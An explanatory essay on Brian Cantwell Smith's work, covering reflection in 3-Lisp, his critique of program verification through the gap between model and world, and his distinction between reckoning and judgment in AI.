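# Brian Cantwell Smith's influence on the philosophy of computing and the critique of AI

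## Who was Brian Cantwell Smith, and what did he think computing is?

Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) was a Canadian-born computer scientist and philosopher who spent his career studying what computing is. He first became known for his work in programming languages on reflection, a technique that lets a running program inspect and change its own execution. From there he came to believe that computing involves meaning as much as machinery. The symbols in a computer are about things, and the computer is part of the world those symbols are about. He thought no theory in computer science explained either fact.

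After a short stay at Oberlin College and a job as a programmer at Canada's National Research Council, Smith went to MIT. Patrick Winston, the new head of its AI laboratory, gave him an informal exam on the undergraduate curriculum, and MIT awarded him a bachelor's degree based on that exam so that he could begin graduate work, according to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*. From 1981 to 1996, according to the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith*, he was a principal scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and an adjunct professor of philosophy at Stanford. He helped found Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information and was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. He then taught at Indiana University (1996–2001) and Duke (2001–03) before moving to Toronto, where he was dean of the Faculty of Information for his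 first five years. He retired in August 2025 and died the next month.

### Reflection and 3-Lisp

Smith's work on reflection began as a summer exercise at PARC in June 1976, when he was learning KRL, a language for representing knowledge in AI programs that Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd were designing. In his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) recalled that he decided to describe KRL in KRL because that would force him both to use the language and to talk about it. He never finished, but *Experience with KRL-0* (Bobrow and Winograd 1977) reports that his sketch exposed inconsistencies in the language and became the basis for much of its next version. Henry Thompson, a member of the same group, quoted this account in 2024.

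But Smith wanted a system in which the description controlled what happened. He worked for most of five years on an ambitious language of that kind, MANTIQ, and in February 1981 narrowed the project to Lisp, the usual language of AI research at the time. The resulting dialect, 3-Lisp, ran within weeks. Explaining in English why it worked took the rest of the year and about ten times the effort. In his preface, Smith concluded from this that a program records what is to happen, but the ideas that make sense of it can stay unstated, even in the programmer's own mind.

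Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, set three conditions for reflection. The system must contain an account of itself. That account must be causally connected to the running system, so that a change in either one changes the other. The reasoning part also needs a vantage point far enough from the process to take in the whole and close enough to make out details. He compared reflection to capsizing a canoe in rapids and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. A general description of yourself is useless there, because you need to know what you were doing when you capsized, and your conclusion has to change how you paddle next.

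Lisp programmers already wrote interpreters for Lisp in Lisp itself, which they called metacircular. These were models with no causal connection to the real interpreter running underneath, so they could not look up a value it had given to a variable. Smith connected the model to the real interpreter.

An interpreter in the middle of a computation carries two pieces of state besides the expression it is working on. The *environment* records what each name currently stands for. The *continuation* represents everything that remains to be done once the present expression has produced a result. A 3-Lisp programmer gets at both by writing a reflective procedure, such as this one from the 1984 paper, which tests whether a variable has a value:

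```
(define bound
  (lambda reflect [[var] env cont]
    (if (bound-in-env var env)
        (cont '$T)
        (cont '$F))))
```

Suppose a program sets `x` to 3 and then reaches `(bound x)`. The interpreter finds that `bound` is a reflective procedure. If it were an ordinary procedure, the interpreter would replace `x` with 3 before running the body. Instead, it runs the body directly, as if the body were part of the interpreter's own code one level up, and gives it the unprocessed argument `x`, the environment and the continuation. The body searches the environment, finds `x`, and passes "true" to the continuation. The original program then carries on with that answer in place of `(bound x)`.

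This procedure only reads the state, but others change it. A procedure named `quit` never calls the continuation, so all the pending work disappears. Smith's version of "catch", a construct for escaping from the middle of a calculation, runs code in an environment with an added name, `punt` in his example. Any value given to `punt` goes straight to the continuation saved at the start. In the example, the program is about to add 2 to the result of a multiplication and a division when it reaches `(punt 15)`. It skips the multiplication and division and adds 2 to 15, giving 17. Language designers normally have to build in such a construct, but a 3-Lisp user can define it in a few lines, and can also define `if` and `quote`.

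The reflective code is itself a running program with its own environment and continuation, which are available one level further up. So the design requires an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Smith showed that a finite machine can simulate this tower, because all but a finite number of the levels hold no information of their own. The program that does this is about fifty lines long.

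### The numeral and the number

Smith believed that the tower was simple to build only because he had first repaired Lisp's treatment of meaning. The numeral `2` is a structure inside the machine that stands for a number outside it. Lisp programmers put a quotation mark in front of an expression to refer to the expression itself rather than what it stands for, so `'2` names the numeral. Read strictly, `(+ 1 '2)` adds one to a numeral, which makes no more sense than adding one to the word "two", but every Lisp then in existence returned 3.

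Smith traced this to a rule that Lisp's evaluator obeyed without anyone having stated it. Write $\Phi(s)$ for what a structure $s$ designates, $\Psi(s)$ for what the processor returns when given $s$, and $S$ for the set of structures inside the machine. Then:

$$\text{if } \Phi(s)\in S \text{ then } \Psi(s)=\Phi(s), \text{ otherwise } \Phi(\Psi(s))=\Phi(s).$$

When an expression names something inside the machine, the evaluator returns that thing. When it names something outside, such as a number, the evaluator cannot return it, so it simplifies the expression without changing its meaning. The expression `'2` names a numeral, which the evaluator returns, while `2` names a number, so the evaluator simplifies it. Both results are the numeral `2`, so addition treats them the same.

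Smith built 3-Lisp on an intermediate dialect, 2-Lisp. In both, simplifying an expression $s$ preserves what it designates, so $\Phi(\Psi(s))=\Phi(s)$. The result is always in a normal form that means the same in any context, has no side effects and simplifies only to itself. Smith called this process normalisation.

| Expression | What it designates | Ordinary Lisp returns | 3-Lisp returns |
|---|---|---|---|
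| `2` | the number two | `2` | `2` |
| `'2` | the numeral 2 | `2` | `'2` |
| `(+ 1 2)` | the number three | `3` | `3` |
| `(car '(a . b))`, the first member of a pair | the symbol `a` | `a` | `'a` |

A programmer who wants to move from the name to the thing has to use an operator. For example, `↓'2` gives `2`. Only two operators cross levels this way, according to the draft 3-Lisp manual from Xerox PARC.

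It is harmless in itself that `(+ 1 '2)` yields 3, so one may fairly ask whether changing this justified a new language. Smith answered that under the old rule you can know that X evaluates to Y, and know exactly what Y is, but still not know what X refers to. This is a real ambiguity for a program that handles descriptions of its own code. However, his complaint relies on the large assumption that Lisp expressions mean something before the processor does anything with them. Someone who thinks `'2` means whatever the evaluator makes of it will see the old rule as a convention rather than a mistake. Smith granted that no formal argument could settle this. He called it an empirical claim about the minds of programmers, who cannot learn Lisp without learning that its numerals stand for numbers.

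### What programmers kept

Other language designers wanted Smith's reflection mechanism more than the philosophy behind it. Friedman and Wand (1984) subtitled their paper *Reification* "Reflection without Metaphysics" and built a language, Brown, that passed the interpreter's state to the program without a tower of interpreters. Jim des Rivières, who worked with Smith on the implementation of 3-Lisp, noted in *Comments on a Draft of "Reification"* (1984) that they wanted to understand Smith's idea without adopting his philosophical positions.

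Des Rivières thought Brown lost something by having a single interpreter. When a program handed back a saved state, the interpreter had to discard whatever state it had accumulated in the meantime. 3-Lisp avoided this loss by moving the inquiring piece of program up a level. Yet des Rivières, though he was Smith's collaborator, favoured Brown overall, which had nearly the same power and was easier to learn. He valued 3-Lisp for the ideas it illustrated.

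The tower soon drew sceptics too. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) found their first model lopsided and set out to describe the tower in standard mathematical semantics, without using reflection to explain reflection. They gave the interpreter a "metacontinuation", an extra piece of context that represents the state of every level above. In the new version of Brown, the procedure `jump` ends the current interpreter and delivers a value to the one above, so a user can climb from level 0 to 1 to 2 and beyond by calling it repeatedly. Alan Bawden later argued in *Reification without Evaluation* (online 2004) that anyone could build such a tower with a little common sense.

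The technique reached working programmers most visibly through *The Art of the Metaobject Protocol* (1991), by Gregor Kiczales, des Rivières and Bobrow, which describes CLOS, the object system of Common Lisp. In CLOS, classes and methods are themselves objects, and the protocol documents which operations on them a programmer may override. Someone who dislikes the order in which a class inherits from its parents can define a new kind of class that computes the order differently, without changing the rest of the language. This is Smith's two-way causal connection, applied to an object system and restricted to chosen points. The link to 3-Lisp is well documented. One author had worked on 3-Lisp, another had led the KRL project, and HOPL's *3-LISP*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, lists CLOS among the systems that 3-Lisp influenced.

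Language designers adopted reflection without Smith's semantic point. Common Lisp still returns 3 for `(+ 1 '2)`. Close readers of the thesis do notice the point. The programming blog Cofault, for example, explains 3-Lisp through the two operations that Lisp's evaluation conflates. But the language designers showed that reflection has most of its practical benefits without the semantic repair. In 1984 Smith had claimed that a reflective version of an unrepaired Lisp would be more complicated and harder to understand, not that it was impossible.

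### Computation in the wild

Smith later moved on from some of his 1984 assumptions. In that year's paper he still described a computer's contents as formal objects, because he took computation to be formal symbol manipulation, and he left out sensors and mechanical arms. Later in the 1980s, in *The Correspondence Continuum*, he argued that the clean distinctions 3-Lisp enforced between using and mentioning a symbol were too rigid for the way people represent things (Rapaport reproduces the abstract at the University at Buffalo). His 1985 paper on program correctness was mainly about the gap between a program's model and the world.

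"The Foundations of Computing" (2002) gives the fullest statement of where this led. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, summarized the essay in nine theses in his course notes, *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (2010). Smith held a theory of computing to three standards. It must fit "computation in the wild", meaning everything people actually build and do with computers. It must explain the ideas computing depends on, such as representation and interpretation. And it must be able to support a theory of mind, since cognitive scientists claim that the mind computes.

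Smith examined seven accounts of what computing is: what an abstract machine can effectively do, the execution of algorithms, the calculation of functions, the behaviour of machines with a finite number of discrete states, information processing, the work of what AI researchers called physical symbol systems, and the manipulation of symbols without regard to their meaning. He found that none of them supplies a theory of intentionality, the property of being about something, as a payroll record is about an employee.

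The last account interested him most, because it defines computing by the absence of meaning. If computers manipulate symbols formally, then symbols are separate from the things they mean, and the machine works only on the symbols. Smith replied that real computing is "participatory", because what the symbols mean overlaps with what the machine acts on. A directory listing is about files in the same computer. A braking controller has a symbol for wheel speed and also changes the wheel speed. The computer is part of the world and acts in it, which is what embeddedness means. Smith went through five senses of "formal", from "independent of meaning" to "mathematical", and argued that computing is formal in none of them.

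He also reversed the textbook picture of the Turing machine. Students learn that marks on the machine's tape represent numbers. Smith claimed that the theory instead uses numbers to represent marks, and that its results concern which physical arrangements can turn into which others, and what resources that takes. On this reading computability theory is a good mathematics of causation. As a theory of computing, though, it fails the first of Smith's standards, because it leaves out meaning and so does not describe programmers' practice. Programmers choose data structures by what they are to represent, and call a program wrong when its records do not match the facts. By that standard, a computer scientist who accepts Smith's reading cannot treat meaning as a matter only for the machine's users.

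Smith concluded that computers are not a natural kind (a category with a nature of its own, such as gold or water), so there can be no theory of computation as such, only a theory of meaningful artefacts in general. He thought this made computing more important, because it makes computers a laboratory for studying how meaning arises in a physical world. In his notes, Rapaport refers students to a 2003 critique by Jerry DeJohn and Eric Dietrich.

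### Registration

One of the nine theses is that a theory of computing needs an ontology, a theory of what exists. Rapaport (2007), in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, refers readers to Smith's earlier book, *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), for the beginnings of one. The connection between computing and ontology is easiest to see in programming. For example, the designer of a university database has to decide whether a course that runs every autumn is one course or many, and the physical facts about the lectures don't settle the question. Yet theories of meaning, including Smith's own in 1984, normally assume a world already divided into objects for symbols to refer to.

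Smith called this dividing *registration*, which means finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. He thought objects come out of a relation between someone who registers and a world that is richer and messier than any one way of registering it. He did not think people invent the world, since it resists bad registrations. He warned theorists in particular against reading their own categories into a machine and then presenting them as discoveries about it.

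Smith used an imagined "super-sunflower" to explain how a physical thing could come to register anything. An ordinary sunflower follows the sun because light drives its movement, and it stops when the sun passes behind a tree. The super-sunflower keeps turning at the right speed while the sun is hidden, so it is facing the right way when the sun comes out. Its movement still matches the sun's position, even though sunlight is no longer driving it. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), an essay by Drossbucket, a sympathetic reader who had struggled with the book, describes this as a "middle distance" between direct causal coupling and total irrelevance. Representation occurs in that range, and keeping track of something out of reach takes work. The philosopher John Haugeland, a close friend of Smith's, wrote that the book "changes, I think, everything". That is a large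 claim. The book's argument extends from plants and programs to the whole of metaphysics, and a reader can accept the middle distance without accepting all of Smith's conclusions.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport took nearly the opposite view of symbols and meaning, and discussed Smith in two papers whose abstracts he posted at the University at Buffalo. He was responding directly to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Searle concluded that syntax, the handling of symbols by their form, is not enough for semantics. He asked whether anyone would deny this outright, and Rapaport said he would.

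He began with the definition of semantics as the study of relations between symbols and meanings. He proposed that if we bring the meanings into the system as further symbols, those relations become relations among symbols, which is syntax. He then treated understanding as recursive. We understand one domain in terms of another, and that one in terms of a third, but the chain must end in a domain we understand in terms of itself, through familiarity with its internal patterns. Finally, he held that a first-person view, from inside the system, makes the outside view unnecessary for explaining cognition.

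Rapaport in effect proposes that relations inside the system can also serve as reference, which conflicts with Smith's view. Lisp's evaluator also deals only in symbols. Given an expression for a number, it returns a numeral, because, as Smith remarked, no computer can return the planet that the name "Hesperus" designates. Smith counted what the processor does with an expression as one semantic relationship among several, but he denied that it was the same as reference, which can be to things outside the machine.

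Rapaport may be right about *understanding*, and he limits his claim to cognition. A person's grasp of "Hesperus" plausibly does consist in how the word connects with other words, images and memories. But whether a hospital's record of a patient's blood type is correct depends on the patient's blood, and adding symbols to the database cannot change that. Smith's participatory systems constantly raise this question of correctness, which Rapaport's internal view was not meant to answer.

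### The last book

Smith completed his account of computing in *Computational Reflections*, which MIT Press published in May 2026, eight months after his death. According to the publisher, he argues that the standard foundations of computer science deal with mechanism and almost completely ignore meaning, which every computational practice relies on, and he traces the history of how this came about. He had reached much the same diagnosis in 1982, when he noticed that his own working program encoded what 3-Lisp did but not what its expressions stood for.

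Independent reviews are hard to find seven months after publication, but Penguin Random House's page for the book carries endorsements from the philosopher Joseph Rouse and from Winograd, whose language Smith had tried to describe in its own terms fifty years earlier. Rouse calls Smith's reflections indispensable for computer scientists and philosophers. Winograd credits Smith with exposing the error of "confusing symbols with reality" and applies that criticism to generative AI.

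## Why can a program that has been proved correct still do the wrong thing?

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The alarm was caused by the rising moon, which reflected the station's radar signals back to earth. The system's designers had not foreseen this.

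Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with this incident. He wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war that an international association of physicians held in Budapest. Over the previous ten years, the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification. A specification is a formal statement of what the program should do, without saying how. Smith asked whether we could all feel safer if programmers proved the warning and launch systems correct, and answered no.

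### Program, model and world

A program's designer has to decide what to take into account. The designer of a system that administers drugs might treat a patient's absorption rate as proportional to body weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. Smith called this simplified picture of the world a model. Traffic lights also rely on a model. Their designers assumed that vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so the lights often don't respond to bicycles. Smith once saw the cross-traffic get a green light while a tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the tractor was slower than the designers had assumed.

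Smith did not think better designers could avoid this. Every model leaves things out, and we could not think without leaving things out. But a computer that injects a drug acts on the whole patient, including everything its model omits. This is the embeddedness described in the previous section.

Smith drew a diagram with the program on the left, the world on the right and the model between them. Verification depends on model theory, a branch of logic that covers the link between program and model. He wrote that there was no theory at all of the link between model and world. At Thule, the program worked correctly according to its model. A proof would probably not have exposed the problem, because the programmers would have based both the program and its specification on a model of the sky that left out the moon.

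### The factoring example

Smith's worked example is a program that splits a number into two factors. Its specification reads:

$$\text{Given } C, \text{ produce } A \text{ and } B \text{ such that } A\times B=C.$$

The program tries pairs of numbers $A$ and $B$ until it finds a pair whose product is the input, and the programmer proves that it meets the specification. The programmer then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof contains no mistake, and the answer meets the specification because 1 times 14 is 14, but the programmer forgot to exclude such answers. If the programmer adds that neither $A$ nor $B$ may be 1, the program could still return −1 and −14, which also multiply to 14.

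Here the programmer knew all the relevant facts about numbers but failed to write down what was wanted, whereas the designers at Thule had missed a fact about the world. Smith treated these as separate problems. A proof solves neither, because it shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. If they disagree, the specification is no more likely to be right than the program, and programmers usually adjust both.

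Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop speaking of correctness and call what they prove "relative consistency". He thought the usual term was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He still valued the proofs, because trying to construct one forces programmers to spell out their model, and they often find simple bugs in the process.

Even a careful specification can leave gaps. Smith imagined a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet these terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer could also put a running toaster inside a working refrigerator and complain that it was too warm. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of the time did not have. Smith granted that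 specifications are easier to write in what Winograd called systematic domains, such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and relations are regular.

### Reliable, not correct

In practice, people trust a program because it has worked for a long time in its intended setting. Nobody could test a defence against nuclear missiles this way. Smith pointed out that simulation, the obvious substitute, tests only the left side of his diagram, because a simulation is also built from a model. A simulation of Thule would have included radar echoes from the moon only if a designer had already thought of them.

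Smith then compared computers with people. A soldier who murders civilians can face a court martial even if he was following orders. We know instructions are incomplete, so we depend on people's judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. We therefore ask people to be reliable, and we call particular actions correct or incorrect. Smith did not rule out a responsible computer in principle, though he thought the AI of 1985 was about as far from one "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". Judgment became the central idea of his later critique of AI.

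Even a responsible machine would sometimes be wrong, as responsible people are. Smith was as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds whether to annihilate Europe as he was about a machine doing so, since people also reason from partial models. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

### The missile-defence dispute

Smith listed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, of which he was the first president, among his affiliations on the paper. Its members worried about the military's growing dependence on computers. In March 1983 President Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Smith cited an estimate that the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", would need at least ten million lines of code. Verification at the time worked on programs of up to several hundred lines.

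On June 28, 1985, the day the Budapest congress opened, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the panel advising the initiative on its battle-management software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation. He had consulted for the military for years and said that his objections were not political. He argued that the designers could not know in advance how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions, and that the battle would be over before anyone could fix a bug. He also explained why software is less trustworthy than a bridge or an amplifier. In most engineering, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so engineers can test some cases and trust the ones in between, but they can't rely on this with software.

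Parnas's essay on verification comes closest to Smith's argument. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Even if someone proved that the whole system met a specification, he wrote, nobody could prove that the specification described what people expected of the system. The factoring example shows the same thing, but Parnas presented it as something he had learned from twenty years in software engineering. Most of his case concerned size, testing and an enemy who could change the facts on the day of an attack, which did not require a general theory of models.

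### Who cites Smith, and who only agrees

The argument over verification intensified sharply in 1988, when the philosopher James Fetzer published "Program Verification: The Very Idea". Fetzer argued that a program running on a machine is a physical process, so no mathematical proof can guarantee what it will do. Ten computer scientists, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in "Editorial Process Verification", a 1989 letter in *Communications of the ACM*. They replied that verification researchers had never promised such a guarantee and had carefully described the limits of proofs in their technical papers.

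Jon Barwise, a logician at Stanford, tried to settle the quarrel, and his work is the clearest early case of Smith's influence. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thanked Smith for years of conversation about modelling and cited the 1985 paper. He diagnosed a "Fallacy of Identification", which is confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. He then distinguished program correctness from computer system correctness. A program is correct if it carries out the intended algorithm, and Barwise thought that proofs could help a great deal here, because engineers build computers and can model them well. A computer system is correct if it does its job in the world, and proving that requires a model of its surroundings and its users. He cited Smith on this point and added that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Barwise accepted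 the gap between model and world but kept the word "correctness".

Fetzer also listed Smith's paper among the references in *Philosophical Aspects of Program Verification* (1991). In 1993 he, Timothy Colburn and Terry Rankin reprinted it in the anthology *Program Verification*, alongside founding papers of the field by John McCarthy, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, and in 1999 he made it the starting point of an article on models in computer science. His own argument differed from Smith's in that he doubted that a physical machine must behave as the mathematics predicts, while Smith's example would have gone wrong even on a machine that worked perfectly.

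The paper's reach is hard to measure by counting citations. The University at Buffalo's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* lists a journal version, a Stanford technical report and reprints in two anthologies, from 1991 and 1993. Authors cite different versions, so a count for any one of them is too low.

Among software engineers, Smith's influence is best documented in the case of Michael Jackson, a British specialist in software requirements. Edgar Daylight, a historian of computing who interviewed Jackson and produced a book with him, reported in a 2017 blog post that Smith's paper had inspired Jackson. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Jackson applied the same limit to formal reasoning about computers that control physical things, saying that it can show the presence of error but never its absence.

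Daylight also connects Smith with Leveson. In her 2020 column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". This is almost exactly relative consistency, and Daylight sets it beside Smith's and Jackson's work. However, he does not say that she took the idea from Smith, and she could have found it elsewhere. The letter she signed in 1989 had treated the limits of proof as common knowledge among verifiers. When she criticised a National Academies report, its editors replied in a letter to Communications of the ACM that the report had already made her arguments and cited their earlier origins.

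Avra Cohn, who worked on hardware verification at Cambridge, explained in 1989 that verification relates two models, one of the chip and one of the designers' intentions. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021), a textbook by the late Joseph Goguen, credits this point to her. A writer who says that proofs connect only models may therefore never have read Smith.

In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) quote Smith's complaint that computing lacks "genuine theories of content" and pay tribute to him in a footnote. They think that as verification became more popular, researchers in formal methods lost interest in what software means where people use it. They propose that designers, programmers and users agree on one vocabulary of actions and facts and use it in the interface, the code and the event log.

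### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied computer-related aircraft accidents, objected in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) that Smith used "model" for two different things. A tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a facsimile that differs from the real aircraft in size and material. Counting five oranges in a bowl requires no facsimile because, according to the philosopher Penelope Maddy, the number is a feature of the bowl's contents that we can perceive. If a specification mentions only features like this, it describes the world directly, and whatever follows from it is true of the world.

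Smith might reply that we reach the world only through models. Ladkin compared this with a view often attributed to John Locke, that we perceive only ideas in our own minds. Bishop Berkeley objected that we could then never find out whether the ideas resemble the objects. Similarly, designers with no access to the world except through models could not tell a good model from a bad one. If they do have other access, they can sometimes write what they find directly into the specification.

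Ladkin also rejected Smith's remark that all conceptualisation does some "violence to its subject matter". A description can leave something out without distorting it. For example, the statement that a jacket is red stays true whether or not it mentions the jacket's size.

Ladkin divided a computer system into requirements, hardware, and the software and logical design between them. People can use logic to settle whether the software and logical design meet their specification. Hardware breaks down, but an engineer can allow for this by proving the weaker statement that either the hardware has failed or the system does what it should. A proof that covers human operators needs a similar condition, that the system behaves properly provided they follow their instructions. Ladkin noted that parts of the Airbus A320 crew manual already had a formal specification.

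Ladkin found no such device for requirements, which he called "the logical weak point". Requirements can be certain if they are purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. But he accepted that people may be unable to establish precisely whether the drug dispenser or the missile-warning system does what its users intend.

This concedes the cases that Smith wrote about. Ladkin was right that Smith's general statements about proof were too broad, but Smith had already made an exception for mathematics. The jacket example also proves less than it seems to, because a description can safely leave things out, while a rule for action may not be able to. For example, "A strong radar echo from that direction means missiles" is false because it leaves out the moon.

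The argument from Berkeley doesn't refute Smith either, because he agreed that we can compare models with the world. In one of his examples, a robot reaches for a wheel and its sensors show whether its model was accurate. But this gives the robot experience of only one case, and a proof was supposed to cover cases that nobody had experienced.

### Paulson's defence of testing and proof

Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had co-signed a letter against Fetzer in 1989, returned to the subject in March 2025 with *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He never mentions Smith in it. He argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. All models simplify, he says, and engineers have to deal with each simplifying assumption somehow. In his 2017 survey, *Computational Logic*, he had written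 that if the model is too unrealistic, proofs about it will miss some kinds of failure.

Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how his colleagues test seL4, an operating-system kernel that they have fully verified. They still test code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. The last test checks for the kind of mistake in Smith's factoring example.

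Paulson's defence also exposes a weakness in Smith's preference for experience over proof. After a short drive, a motorist can predict how a car will handle a steep hill. Software is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Years of use may never include that case, while a proof covers every case in the model. Paulson writes that the evidence suggests bugs do not turn up in verified code. Smith called a proof "at best added insurance", which undervalues it for software that attackers search for such rare cases.

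### Proofs in 2026

Computers now check proofs in pure mathematics as well as proofs about software. The mathematical proofs don't weaken Smith's argument. Mathematics is about abstract structures, so he considered the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" there. Mathematicians must still check that a formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but the statement is often short enough to check by reading it.

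Software proofs rest on assumptions that must be trusted. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software problems and supply machine-checked proofs of the fixes. Its guarantee holds only if its axioms are sound and the verified version faithfully matches the code that runs. A panel of language models audits the specifications, and the paper describes their verdicts as "evidence rather than proof".

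Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe, which again raises the question of how well a model matches the world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known programme. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI that would "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" involved. If Smith is right, no system that reasons from a model can fully understand them.

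ARIA has since changed course for other reasons. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann 2026), the programme director's new plan, explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to produce proofs, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to try this on production software and hardware, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. There is some precedent, since seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

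Much of the new plan resembles Smith's arguments. Ammann writes that people must model a system before they can verify it. As AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans have to audit. During operation, monitors would check whether observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment. For scientific models with uncertain causes, Ammann suggests a shift "from correctness to consistency". But the plan's seventeen recommended readings include nothing by Smith, and engineers could have learned all this from their own practice.

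*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research goal and says such models "remain challenging to construct". Many AI systems learn a "world model", an internal simulator that predicts the results of their actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make such a system safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, memory, planning or execution.

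One response, proposed in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), is to write the simulator as a program that people can read and verify. Errors in a learned simulator then no longer affect an AI system's test score. This helps, but Smith's objection to simulation still applies, because the score measures only how the system behaves in the coded world.

Even if the model were perfect, a separate limit would remain on the left side of Smith's diagram. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verification system must fail to certify some sufficiently complex behaviour that complies with the rules.

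*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) comes closest to addressing the link between model and world. It calls for world models whose error people can measure and whose consequences they can formally analyse. An agent would keep correcting its model as it acted. Smith said only that no theory of this link existed in 1985, so a reliable measure of the error would be a start on one. But an agent learns about its errors from situations it has already met, and the system at Thule had only recently gone into service when the moon rose.

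## What is the difference between reckoning and judgment, and has it held up?

In 1985 Smith wrote that we depend on people to act reliably in situations their instructions don't cover. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he asked what enables people to do this, and whether AI systems have it too. He called it judgment, which he defined as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. He argued that AI systems instead have reckoning, or skill at calculation. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a 2019 talk, he described reckoning as a kind of intelligence at which computers excel, and he did not intend the term as an insult.

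### The argument

The book's central argument has five steps.

1. An intelligent system has to register the world for itself. It cannot receive the objects ready-made.
2. To register something as an object, the system must be able to tell appearance from reality, and the object from a description of it.
3. That difference must matter to the system itself.
4. Nothing matters to present AI systems, because they have nothing at stake.
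5. Present AI systems therefore reckon and do not judge.

Smith illustrated the first step with the islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario. A map shows a definite number of islands, but an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water does not, because no exact height turns an outcrop into an island. Early AI programs, which reasoned by logic, started from something like the map. Their programmers supplied the objects, and the programs could not detect when those objects failed to fit the world. In a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Elliott Hauser mentions a kind of program that might recommend boiling a kidney to cure an infection. Neural networks start from something closer to the photograph, and Smith thought this explained much of their success.

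For the second step, he imagined a user who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer obeys, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it had only the description "what is in the drive", which the wrong stick also fits. An engineer could make the computer check a serial number, but this only adds a second description, which a trickster could also satisfy. A person understands that the description was a way of picking out one particular stick, and that the stick is what matters when the two no longer match. In passages that Drossbucket quotes, Smith called this deferring to the world.

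### Giving a damn

The third step comes from Smith's friend John Haugeland, to whom he dedicated the book. Haugeland held that a thinker must "give a damn", and he explained the idea through science in a 2006 interview, Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. Scientists put a theory at risk by running experiments that might contradict it, but a contradiction changes nothing unless somebody minds it and tries to resolve it. Without people who mind, the theory would not be held to any standard, and calling it right or wrong about the world would be empty. Haugeland added a rarer and deeper kind of responsibility, being prepared to give up the whole theory when every repair fails.

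Smith's conclusion depends mostly on the third step. Engineers have made progress on the first two. A current AI agent that reads in a log that someone has changed the USB stick could well stop and ask the user what to do. If skills like these were enough for judgment, Smith's conclusion would hold only until the next generation of systems. The third step also makes the fourth relevant, since having nothing at stake is a defect only if thinking requires a stake.

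Haugeland's scientist cares whether a theory is true, but judgment as Smith defines it also requires ethical commitment, and a person can be scrupulous about facts while being indifferent to other people. Both men drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Maya Krishnan, in an *Oxonian Review* piece excerpted by enowning (2020), observed that Smith adds to Heidegger's philosophy ethical content that has no obvious origin in Heidegger's texts. Drossbucket had trouble working out what Smith means by "judgment" for a related reason. In some passages it is the ability to take an object as an object, and in others it is wisdom, prudence and "even virtue". Smith's argument supports the first meaning much better than the second.

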